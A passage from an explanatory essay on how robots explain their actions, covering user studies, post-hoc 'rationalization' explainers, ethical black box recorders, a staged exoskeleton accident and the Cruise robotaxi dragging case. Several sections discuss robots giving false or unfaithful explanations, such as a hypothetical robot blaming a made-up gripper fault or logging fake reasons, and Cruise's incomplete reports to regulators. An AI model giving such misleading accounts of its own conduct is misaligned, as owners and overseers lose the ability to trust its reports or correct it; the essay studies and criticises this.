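| How likely the robot is to fail | 13 |

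People almost always wanted the moral reason, and they were about equally divided on whether the robot should also give the practical one. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action changed this. One participant who wanted only the moral reason wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor". Another wanted both, reasoning that a person who heard that the robot couldn't do it anyway would stop insisting.

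The practical reason might be more popular in ordinary life. These participants already knew what the robot could do, so they learned nothing from hearing it again. They also considered all the orders wrong, rating even those with an empty cup an average of 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness, so the experiment doesn't cover orders whose wrongness people might dispute.

This preference can conflict with giving a faithful explanation. Suppose a robot checks whether it can do something before it checks whether it should, and stops at the first failure. If someone orders it to throw hot coffee at Gabbie, it refuses because its arm is too weak, without checking the norm against hurting people. The faithful explanation, that its arm is too weak, is the one participants chose 13 times. The designers could please more people by having the robot mention the harm to Gabbie, but the harm played no part in the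 refusal. They would do better to have the robot check the norm too, so that it can faithfully give the reason people prefer.

### Cookies, two dollars and hidden motives

A listener can also reject a robot's reason because it doesn't fit the robot. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked people to imagine that they are on a walk when a stranger, either a human or a Nao robot, approaches with a box of cookies. The stranger says that it has been eating with friends and would like to give away one of the leftover cookies. In some versions, it also offers two dollars to anyone who eats one.

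Earlier experiments had found that overly generous offers make people imagine "phantom costs", hidden motives or risks that would explain the generosity. Lebrun and colleagues suspected that the robot's story added to the problem, because robots don't eat. Their 292 participants found the story much less believable from a robot than from a human, rating its plausibility at an average of 2.75 out of 7 for the robot and 5.45 for the human.

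When participants found the story less plausible, they suspected bad intentions more, trusted the speaker less and were less likely to accept the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues had expected implausibility to damage trust in the speaker's morals more than trust in its competence, but they found no difference.

The researchers measured plausibility with a single question and didn't vary it directly, so the direction of cause is uncertain. People who already distrusted the robot may have rated its story as implausible for that reason. The researchers suggest that future experiments have the same robot give some participants a more plausible explanation and others a less plausible one.

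If plausibility does have this effect, it could put a truthful robot at a disadvantage. The robot that ran to save a cardboard figure outside a cinema has a true but rather unlikely explanation, and its owner may well suspect that the company is hiding something. The owner would find it easier to believe a false story about saving a real woman. Listeners know enough about robots to reject a claim that one had dinner with friends, but they can't judge a claim about the temperature of its gripper in the same way.

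### Short encounters with unfamiliar robots

Studies like these are cheap to run, and they let researchers change one sentence while keeping everything else the same. The cookie study took participants about three minutes and paid them £0.40. But they only looked at a picture, read a few lines and said what they would do, with no real robot or cookie involved. Someone whose dog is missing may respond to a justification quite differently from someone reading about a missing dog in a survey.

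The robot's physical presence can matter. The video version of *Framing Effects* found no significant effects, but a version with the robot in the room found a few. People held the robot less responsible for one type of behaviour when it appealed to what was normal. People who explained the behaviour differently from the robot preferred to stay further away from it, but they didn't report trusting it less, so a study that only asked about trust would have missed this effect.

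People may also be less willing to credit robots with moral competence outside such scenarios. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military decisions, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," wrote one. Some withheld credit even when they agreed with the advice. These participants were judging advice about a decision, so their doubts may not apply to a robot that justifies something it has already done. Still, their doubts are a reason for caution about Phillips and Malle's conclusion.

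A single encounter also can't show how quickly people stop accepting a good justification. The owner might accept "a person's life matters more" once, but after a third lost dog she would want to know why the robot keeps finding people in danger.

### Reasons that only have to sound right

Larger and more realistic experiments would still measure what listeners think of a reason, which doesn't depend on whether the reason is true. Kox and colleagues' game shows this, though unintentionally. An experimenter in the next room controlled the partner, and the explosion was scripted. The two reasons given, that a sensor was too weak and that the robot had weighed speed against safety, were both invented, but the students' trust still rose or fell in response to them.

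*Rationalization* (2018), by Ehsan, Harrison, Riedl and colleagues, described an early program designed to give explanations that sounded right for actions in the video game Frogger. The player has to get a frog across a busy road and a river. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they played, and matched the remarks to the state of the game and the player's move. They then trained a neural network to translate states and moves into remarks, much as translation software learns from pairs of sentences in two languages. Given a new situation and a move, the network produced something a human player might have said, such as that it was waiting for a gap between the cars.

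A separate program chose the frog's moves. It had learned to play by trial and error and had never seen the players' remarks. Raters found the human-sounding rationales more satisfying than a version that only announced its moves or one that gave numerical values for them. Ehsan and colleagues later tested two styles of rationale and, according to Hanson and colleagues' summary, found that people preferred broad explanations to narrowly focused ones.

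The researchers openly defined a rationalization as an explanation of the program's behaviour as if a human had performed it. Such an explanation may be good enough for a game, where a spectator mostly wants a running commentary. But the network would have produced much the same sentence whether the frog waited because of the cars or because of a quirk in its training. The raters couldn't have noticed the difference, because they saw only the move and the sentence.

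Suppose the rental company did the same with a thousand human dog walkers. Its network would learn that when a walker drops the leash near someone who is stumbling, the walker usually says it was to help. If the robot's gripper then failed just as a woman stumbled, the robot would tell the owner it had let go to save her. This would be false, though nobody at the company had written a lie, and the owner would probably rate the answer highly.

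Two years after *Rationalization*, Jacovi and Goldberg warned about separate explainers trained on human explanations, and their warning applies directly to this design. Since then, general-purpose language models have made fluent reasons much easier to produce, without the need to record people for each task. Researchers now put more effort into testing whether such reasons match what the model does. The shopping robot avoids this problem by computing its answers from the rules it acted on.

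### A comforting falsehood about the dog

Some false accounts are deliberate and kind. Suppose the robot let go on purpose, and a car then killed the dog. When the distraught owner asks what happened, the robot could say that its gripper failed. She might find this easier to bear than hearing that it had weighed up what to do and let her dog go. If she reacted like Kox's students, she would also think better of the robot.

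The lie has some merit. The dog is dead either way, and people often soften bad news for one another. If the owner never intends to use the robot again, the truth probably wouldn't improve any decision.

*Should Care Robots Answer?*, a philosophical paper, sets two requirements for the moral quality of a care robot's explanation, sincerity and an orientation toward moral standards. Even if a robot has no convictions to be sincere about, its designers can require it to give the reasons it has on record. A blunt account of the choice would meet that requirement, but the false story about the gripper would not.

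The lie also makes it harder to repair the harm. *After Harm* applies the philosopher Walker's work on moral repair to harm caused by algorithms. Two of the tasks Walker describes are placing responsibility on those who share it and acknowledging the wrong done to the victim. Blaming a made-up gripper fault does neither. It shifts responsibility from the people who set the robot's priorities to the hardware. And if the owner thinks the damage was bad luck and the robot never made a decision, she can't argue that it should have shouted a warning first.

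A human dog walker would tell this lie once, to someone he knows, but a robot's lie would be a policy in software that the company might install in thousands of machines. The company would benefit every time an owner believed it. Once owners found out, they would have reason to doubt every report of a gripper fault, including the true ones, and such reports would no longer comfort them.

This doesn't mean the robot must describe the accident in full to someone who is crying. It can say that the dog has died, that it is arranging for someone to be with her, and that she can ask for the details whenever she wants. If she asks whether it let go on purpose, it should say yes and tell her about the woman.

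## A staged exoskeleton accident: what a data recorder can establish

An owner who hears from a robot that its gripper failed can't check that explanation unless something recorded what the gripper did. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed fitting every robot with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store the robot's sensor readings and internal states. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, explain that they call the recorder "ethical", though it doesn't judge the robot's conduct, because they think it would be irresponsible to put robots among people without one.

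Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that a flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds.

### One-way data and overwritten records

The ethical black box receives data from a robot's sensors, decision software and motors. It sends nothing back to them, so a fault in the recorder can't affect how the robot operates.

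Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) says that Winfield's team tested model recorders on small robots, including the e-puck and the MIRO, before drafting a standard. The draft has three types of record:

- A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives contact details for a responsible person.
- A single "data data" record works as an index. It gives the number of operational records in memory, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go.
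- All the other records, called "robot data", contain what the robot sensed, did and decided.

When the memory is full, each new robot data record overwrites the oldest. The draft suggests storing motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten, and a user's commands whenever they occur. Its sample index lists 400 records, which would cover about 13 minutes at one record every two seconds. If the dog-walking robot took 15 minutes to get home, it would have erased the record of letting go. A real recorder would surely have more memory, but the draft sets no minimum.

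A two-second interval may also be too long. When the gripper overheated, it opened by itself one second before the woman stumbled, so records two seconds apart might not show which happened first.

### A record of the dropped leash

Here is an invented record for the leash case, using the draft's fields and format but leaving out the entry for the record's length. The robot has just decided to let go:

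| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RD | Robot data record |
| ebbD 2026:10:05 | Date |
| ebbT 17:42:08:300 | Time on the recorder's clock |
| botT 17:42:08:290 | Time on the robot's clock |
| actD 007:+0090.00 | Gripper angle that the software ordered (90° is fully open) |
| actV 007:+0012.00 | Actual gripper angle, just starting to open |
| tmpV 03:+0041 | Gripper temperature, 41°C |
| camF 01:00307200:(image) | Picture from the front camera |
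| decC 0031:person in path of van | Decision 31, "release leash", with the reason |
| chkS 7B20E41C | Checksum, for detecting damaged data |

The two gripper angles, commanded and actual, are the most useful entries. If the gripper had opened by itself, the recorder would show a command of 0° while the actual angle rose, a high temperature, and no decision to release the leash. The shopping robot's program needed this distinction between commands and movements to avoid justifying an accident as a choice. If the robot had misheard a shout as an order to let go, the record could include both the words its speech recognition produced and a clip of the sound, so that anyone could compare them.

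If the robot had mistaken a cardboard figure for a person, only the picture would be different. The owner would see the mistake at once if the recorder had stored a picture at the right moment.

However, all these fields are optional. The draft requires only the record's own length, date and time, the time on the robot's clock, and the checksum, so a company could comply with a recorder that stored nothing about what its robot did. The draft's sample record omits the robot's clock time, even though that field is required.

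A manufacturer that uses the decision field can still leave the reason blank. The field has no separate place for the alternatives the robot rejected or the weight it gave them, but manufacturers can define extra fields.

The draft also doesn't specify where the reason should come from. A planner with explicit rules can record the rule it applied, but a trained network has no such rule. A language model could record the reasoning it writes out before acting, though that reasoning may not be what produced the action. A company could also secretly program its robots to let go whenever a dog pulled too hard, and have them record "person in path of van" every time. An investigator would need the camera images to discover that the recorded reason was false.

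### The scuffle and the fall

Winfield's team staged accidents with real robots and volunteers to find out how investigators would use such records. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one staged in February 2024 at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, in a room set up with shelves and boxes to represent a warehouse.

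The volunteer playing a worker called Paul wore an exoskeleton, a motorised frame strapped to his arms that helps with lifting. Sensors measure electrical activity in the biceps and triceps, and the software uses these readings to decide when to drive the elbow motors. The recorder was designed to store 12 values every second. Six were muscle readings and motor decisions, and six were the position, torque (turning force) and temperature of each elbow.

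Only Paul's volunteer knew the whole story in advance. The others knew their own roles and improvised, so that they would see or discover the accident for the first time as it happened.

Paul wears an exoskeleton to lift boxes onto high shelves while his co-worker Mike scans the labels and supervises him. An argument between them turns into a scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him on purpose. Paul denies pushing him and says Mike was goading him and trying to throw him off balance.

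Mike goes home. Paul's manager and colleagues urge him to take a break, but he goes back to lifting boxes without waiting for a replacement supervisor. A box falls and hits him in the face. The second supervisor finds him unconscious on the floor, and the paramedic can't move his injured arm because the exoskeleton is stiff.

Two investigators arrived after the performance. They knew what type of robot was involved but not what had happened. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, was already familiar with the idea of a recorder because he had co-written the team's 2020 framework for robot accidents. The investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, then interviewed Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, the manager, the paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer.

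Paul said he had almost reached the shelf when the box fell, and that the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands to protect his face. The manager thought Paul had been too upset after the scuffle to control the exoskeleton properly. After hearing both accounts, the investigators examined the log.

### All zeros, and no muscle data

When Paul fell, every reading in the log went to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost all power, which supported Paul's account over his manager's. They were right about the power. The organisers had disconnected it as planned, while Paul wasn't moving a box, for safety. In a real accident, the investigators' conclusion would have been harder to check.

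Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but it emerged in the debriefing that a fault in the recorder could also have produced them. Part of the recording had already failed that day, so such a fault was a real possibility. The witnesses' evidence makes it much less likely, because Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and the paramedic found it stiff, which a fault in the recorder wouldn't explain.

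The debriefing led to a recommendation that recorders store a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. Zeros alongside a heartbeat would suggest a recording fault, while zeros with no heartbeat would suggest that the robot had failed. Investigators still couldn't tell from the zeros why the power had failed, because a flat battery, a loose cable and an organiser disconnecting the power could all leave the same record.

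The investigators had much less success with the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data. Without that data, they had low confidence in their conclusion and couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped.

The muscle data matter because a man can push someone with his body weight while keeping his elbows still. His arms would probably tense, which the muscle sensors might detect even though the elbow readings stayed the same. The recorder took one reading per second, so it could also have missed a quick shove.

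Even a perfect log wouldn't have settled Mike's complaint that Paul pushed him on purpose. Muscle readings can show that Paul used force, but not what he intended. A recorder can capture more about a robot that makes its own decisions, because it can store the decision as well as the movement. The log of the dropped leash could therefore show that the robot let go deliberately, if the company used the decision field.

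The investigators said afterwards that they should have read the log before the interviews, to ask more pointed questions. They also saw a risk in this, because logs are persuasive but incomplete. If they had seen first that the exoskeleton's arms hadn't moved, they might have questioned Mike as if he were lying. They found the data hard to interpret, and the dog's owner would probably find a spreadsheet of gripper angles even harder. The investigators wanted a tool that could plot the readings or play them back.

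This was one staged accident with two investigators, and no second team tried to solve it without the log. It shows how people can use a recorder in an investigation, but we can't tell from it how much difference the recorder makes.

The same limits appear in a fictional case that Winfield and colleagues use to illustrate their framework. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her home robot fails to call for help. The log shows that the robot kept losing its wireless connection and that its sensors were producing bad data, but not what was wrong with the sensors. A cleaner provides the likely explanation when she tells the investigators that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week.

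The investigators then test each suspected cause as HERA does, by asking what would have happened without it. The robot needed its wireless connection to raise the alarm, so it would have failed even with clean, working sensors. If they tested only one factor at a time, they would conclude that the disinfectant made no difference. They still recommend that the cleaner stop using it, which is sensible, because the next robot might have a working connection and damaged sensors.

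### A button for asking why

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) suggests giving robots that help people at home a "Why did you do that?" button. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents a software prototype that works with Gwendolen, a programming language for systems with explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

A plan in Gwendolen consists of an event that triggers it, a condition that the program's beliefs and goals must meet, and a list of steps. While the program runs, the software logs each important change, such as a new belief, a new goal, the choice of a plan, or an action.

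When the user asks about an action, the software searches the log backwards for the most recent choice of a plan that included it. It answers with the condition that made the plan suitable and the event that triggered it. The user can click on a belief in the answer to ask why the program held it. The search can continue until it reaches something the robot perceived or was given at the start.

Suppose the dog-walking robot has a plan for when it sees a person in danger. If a vehicle is approaching and the robot is close enough to help, it lets go of the leash and runs. If the owner asks why it let go, the robot answers that it chose a plan that included letting go because it believed a van was approaching and that it could reach the woman. If the owner then asks why it believed there was a van, the robot answers that it perceived one, and it can't explain any further. If the robot had mistaken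 a cardboard figure for a person, its answers would have followed the same pattern, and the owner would again need the picture.

If the gripper opened by itself, the log wouldn't show the robot letting go. Winikoff says that a robot asked about an action that isn't in its log should answer "I didn't." This would be true, but an owner who can see that her dog is gone will need the gripper's temperature reading to make sense of the answer.

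An answer from the button can also omit why the robot chose one plan over another. When several plans are suitable, Gwendolen by default picks the one that comes first in the program. Suppose the robot also had a plan to hold on to the leash and shout a warning, with the same condition but later in the program. The robot would explain that it let go because a van was approaching and it could reach the woman. It wouldn't mention that it would have held on and shouted if a programmer had put the two plans in the opposite order.

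The prototype doesn't answer questions about why the robot didn't do something, so the owner couldn't ask why it didn't look for the dog. Koeman and colleagues haven't formally evaluated it either, but they showed sample explanations to the developers of a program that guides drones around oil rigs, where the drone chooses a route between the rig's legs according to the wind. The developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether a dog owner could follow them.

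The draft standard for the ethical black box lists answering such questions among the recorder's benefits. But according to a footnote, the robot would have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule that data flow only from the robot to the recorder. A separate device, such as the owner's phone, could instead read the recorder and produce the answer. Alternatively, the robot could keep a second log for its own use. This would take extra memory, but investigators could compare the robot's answers with the recorder's data.

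### What standards and European law require

The engineers' association IEEE has a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups of people, including users and accident investigators. At level 3, users can ask for an explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Charisi and colleagues had proposed both kinds of explanation in 2017. The standard doesn't specify which level a dog-walking robot has to reach.

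European law goes further. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers motor-driven assemblies of moving parts. That would normally include a dog-walking robot, although the law exempts some household appliances and research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. It protects people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on record-keeping. The main logging duties are:

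| Law | What the law requires companies to log | How long they must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Safety-related decisions by software, in autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve | One year |
| Machinery Regulation | Versions of safety software installed after sale | Five years |
| AI Act | Events during the operation of high-risk AI systems | At least six months |

The first of these duties comes closest to what the dog's owner needs, but it might not cover a robot with fixed rules, because such a robot's behaviour doesn't evolve. The records are also only for proving to a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the law, so the duty gives the owner no right to see them.

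It also applies only to software with a safety function, which the regulation defines as one that serves a protective measure against a risk. Software that stops the robot from running into people clearly has one. The company might argue that its robot's job is to walk dogs, and that rescuing strangers from vans isn't one of its protective measures. If that argument succeeded, the company wouldn't have to log the robot's decision to drop the leash.

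None of these logging duties applies yet. According to a table of corrected dates from IBF Solutions, the Machinery Regulation will replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will take longer. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

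The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Robots may never come directly under the AI Act's logging rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the Act and the Machinery Regulation, so they moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves AI in machines mainly to that regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* says that a further legal act still has to add the duties for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. A company designing a dog-walking robot in October 2026 therefore can't yet know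 everything it will have to log.

### Privacy, cost and control of the data

A recorder with enough data to explain how the dog got lost will also have pictures of the woman, the van's driver and anyone else at the crossing. A recorder in a home is even more intrusive. Rose's fictional robot had 24 hours of data on where she and her visitors had been in her flat. Charisi and colleagues said researchers still needed to work out how to protect the privacy of such data.

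Overwriting helps with privacy because a recorder that keeps only a few minutes of data exposes less of people's lives. But overwriting can also destroy the evidence. A sensible compromise would be to keep the memory short and save the last few minutes separately whenever the robot drops a leash, hits something or loses power. The draft standard doesn't include such a trigger.

The images in the draft's examples take up 307,200 bytes each, so storing one every ten seconds takes about 2.7 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Recording a program's reasoning can be more demanding. Koeman and colleagues mention an earlier tool for Java programs that stored everything needed to reproduce a run and was unsuitable for runs longer than a few minutes. Their own log contains only key events, from which the software can reconstruct the rest.

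The larger expense is probably the investigators' time. The staged investigation took two people part of a day, but a real one would take a larger team weeks or months. A company is unlikely to pay for that to investigate a lost dog. For ordinary mishaps, a button that works reasonably well may help owners more than a detailed log that nobody has time to read.

Control of the data is the hardest problem. Winfield and colleagues say that without a recorder, Rose's family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong. A recorder would make them less dependent, but the manufacturer would still decide what the decision codes mean and might treat the robot's ethical reasoning as a trade secret.

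The manufacturer could also alter the data. The draft's checksum can reveal accidental damage to a record, but it isn't cryptographic, so someone who changed a record on purpose could calculate a new checksum to match.

In aviation, information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This rule might encourage companies to be more open. But Winfield and Jirotka want the ethical black box to help establish accountability and responsibility, and an owner seeking compensation for her dog will want to use the log as evidence. A company that expects this has a good reason to leave the optional fields empty.

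The standard should therefore make the decision and gripper fields compulsory for a robot like this one, even if companies dislike it. The owner, or someone independent of the company, should also get a copy of the data as soon as something goes wrong. Otherwise, she will see only what the company chooses to show her. The same problem arose with the vehicle data from a real robotaxi collision.

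## The Cruise robotaxi collision: an account that left out the dragging

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her in front of an empty driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

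Cruise staff briefed several government agencies the next day, and in most of those briefings nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise later hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to study why the car behaved as it did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to study what the company had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out to protect business information. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Quinn Emanuel didn't interview regulators. Still, anyone can use the reports to compare what the car recorded with what the company said.

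### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove straight across the intersection. The woman was crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and then paused in the Nissan's. These are Exponent's figures, with times counted from the moment the robotaxi touched her:

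| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 21.5 feet short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
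| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

The car had been tracking the woman as a pedestrian for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But its software only checked whether either path would conflict with the car's route, not whether the two might hit each other.

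Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent also said that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the robotaxi would have had to brake.

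Koopman (2024) is more critical of the car in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He thinks a pedestrian stuck in the next lane should already have alerted it to danger. He also notes that the car sped up by about 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a trained network predicted that she would be gone in time. The prediction was right, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A machine can therefore break a norm even when its beliefs are correct, although the car's beliefs about later events were wrong.

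### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision in different ways depending on how severe it seemed. The car could make an emergency stop and stay where it was, or it could pull over to the edge of the road to get out of traffic. Exponent traced the choice through these steps:

1. The car detected an impact. To work out which side it was on, the collision software looked up where the car had last tracked nearby objects.
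2. That information was poor. The car had been losing and regaining track of the woman since shortly after the Nissan hit her. By the time of the impact, its lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could pick up only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.
3. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
4. For a side impact, the program prescribed a less severe response than for a frontal one, so the car chose to pull over.
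5. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But the car's map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, and the software rejected the location.
6. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off to find a better one.

Exponent calls the mistaken side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By HERA's test, both errors seem to be causes. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. If the map had been right, the car would presumably have detected that it had already pulled over.

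The car's response depended on where the software located the pedestrian. The software didn't classify her consistently, but Exponent concluded that this didn't affect the response, because the collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. Many people would guess instead that the car failed to register that it had hit a person, and Cruise's chief legal officer described one regulator's main concern in roughly those terms.

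The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle, and not because it had recognized the pedestrian, as one might assume. One of her legs was caught near the left rear wheel, and cameras recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Without the apparent wheel fault, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car might have gone on looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet.

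### A sensible rule and a false belief

If the car had been able to justify itself as the shopping robot does, it might have explained why it moved by saying, "Something hit my side. A car standing in traffic can cause another crash, so I pulled over." This would probably satisfy a passenger in a robotaxi that another car had scraped. Pulling over for that reason is a good rule, and California requires driverless cars to be able to bring themselves to a safe stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition".

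The same words would have been a faithful account of what happened in San Francisco, but a terrible justification for it. The car followed its rule correctly, but the woman was under it, not beside it. If asked why it didn't stay where it was, the car could have replied that staying would have left it in traffic and broken a more important rule. Neither answer would reveal the mistake. A counterfactual about the car's beliefs would be more useful, such as "If I had located the impact at the front, I would have stayed where I was." Anyone who had seen the woman under the car would then know which belief to check.

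Pulling over was reasonable only if the car could rely on its belief about the impact, and its designers had good reason to doubt that it could. By its own rules, the car had just hit something that might be a person, and it had lost track of a pedestrian seconds earlier. Koopman argues that the car should therefore have stayed still until someone at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona approved a move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Even Exponent, which criticises the car little for the first impact, says that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

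The false belief therefore explains why the car chose to pull over, but not why it moved without checking. The designers had let it act on a guess within a twentieth of a second, a decision they would have to justify themselves. The public can't examine their reasoning closely, because much of the section on how the car rates collisions and chooses a response is blacked out.

### What Cruise knew by breakfast

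Cruise had most of the facts within hours. At 3:45 a.m., engineer Matt Wood told colleagues on the company's messaging system that the car had moved after the collision. He had worked out from technical data that it had travelled one or two car lengths, probably with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. By 6:28, they also had a link to a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras, one of which showed the dragging.

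Senior managers were preoccupied with the fire department's omission of the Nissan. The department's first statement said only that rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, and early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone. Cruise was right to correct this, but it did so by showing reporters a 21-second video that ended at about the moment the robotaxi hit the woman, and by telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

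Cruise's communications staff wrote that sentence before they knew about the dragging. What it described was true for only a twentieth of a second. They kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon, after senior members of the team had learned of the dragging. At a meeting that morning, senior managers had considered changing the company's public statement and decided against it. One participant recalled that they feared losing credibility if they edited something they had already agreed on.

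### Letting the video speak for itself

For government officials, Cruise's plan was to play the full video and wait for questions. Quinn Emanuel pieced together what happened on 3 October from interviews, notes and messages:

| Audience | What Cruise showed | Did the dragging come up? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | The full video, which cut out before the car moved again | No |
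| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, with connection problems; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | No |
| California Public Utilities Commission, by phone | Nothing; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered the video | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without problems | Yes, because officials asked |

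The last meeting suggests that a video can be enough if it plays properly and viewers can ask for a replay. Two Cruise employees who first saw it there noticed at once that the car moved again, and one called the moment a "jolt of lightning". But a Cruise vice president who had shown the mayor's office the same video that morning said she hadn't noticed the dragging. Some of the DMV officials were reportedly too shocked by the first impact to watch the rest.

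The plan also relied on officials to ask about something they didn't know had happened. Cruise staff had prepared for questions from NHTSA about the second movement, and their preparation notes record a company lawyer calling it the "biggest issue". When the video failed and nobody asked, the staff didn't mention the movement. The dog's owner could face the same problem if the rental company played her a film of the rescue and offered to answer questions. She would have to guess that the robot had walked home past her dog before she could ask why.

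Some of what Cruise did say made matters worse. A NHTSA official asked whether the car's sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian, and Wood said yes. Exponent's findings don't support a simple yes, because the software detected the pedestrian's legs only briefly and never recognised them. During the same conversation, someone remarked that moving was the last thing you would want to do with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether Wood or an official said this first. The remark probably meant keeping the car still for the rescuers, but an official could easily have left thinking that the car had never moved.

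Even the explanation Cruise had ready for NHTSA was doubtful. According to Quinn Emanuel, Wood planned to say that the remote assistance centre had characterised the accident as a minor collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. But the car had started moving before the remote staff connected to it, and Exponent later attributed the mistake to the car's own software. If the question had come up that morning, NHTSA might have received a plausible but unfaithful explanation from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

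### Three written reports

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October. Less than an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although a federal order required companies to describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise had assigned the report to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging, and the lawyers who saw his draft didn't discuss adding it. In its ten-day update, Cruise said there was nothing new. It didn't include the dragging until its third report, filed on 3 November after pressure from General Motors. There it wrote that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

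The DMV didn't receive the full video until 13 October. It had asked for footage from nine cameras, and Cruise had first shown it a version from six, which left out the angles that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, citing the danger from the cars and the company's failure to disclose the second movement.

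Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles for a software update. The company said a car with the update would have stayed still after the collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

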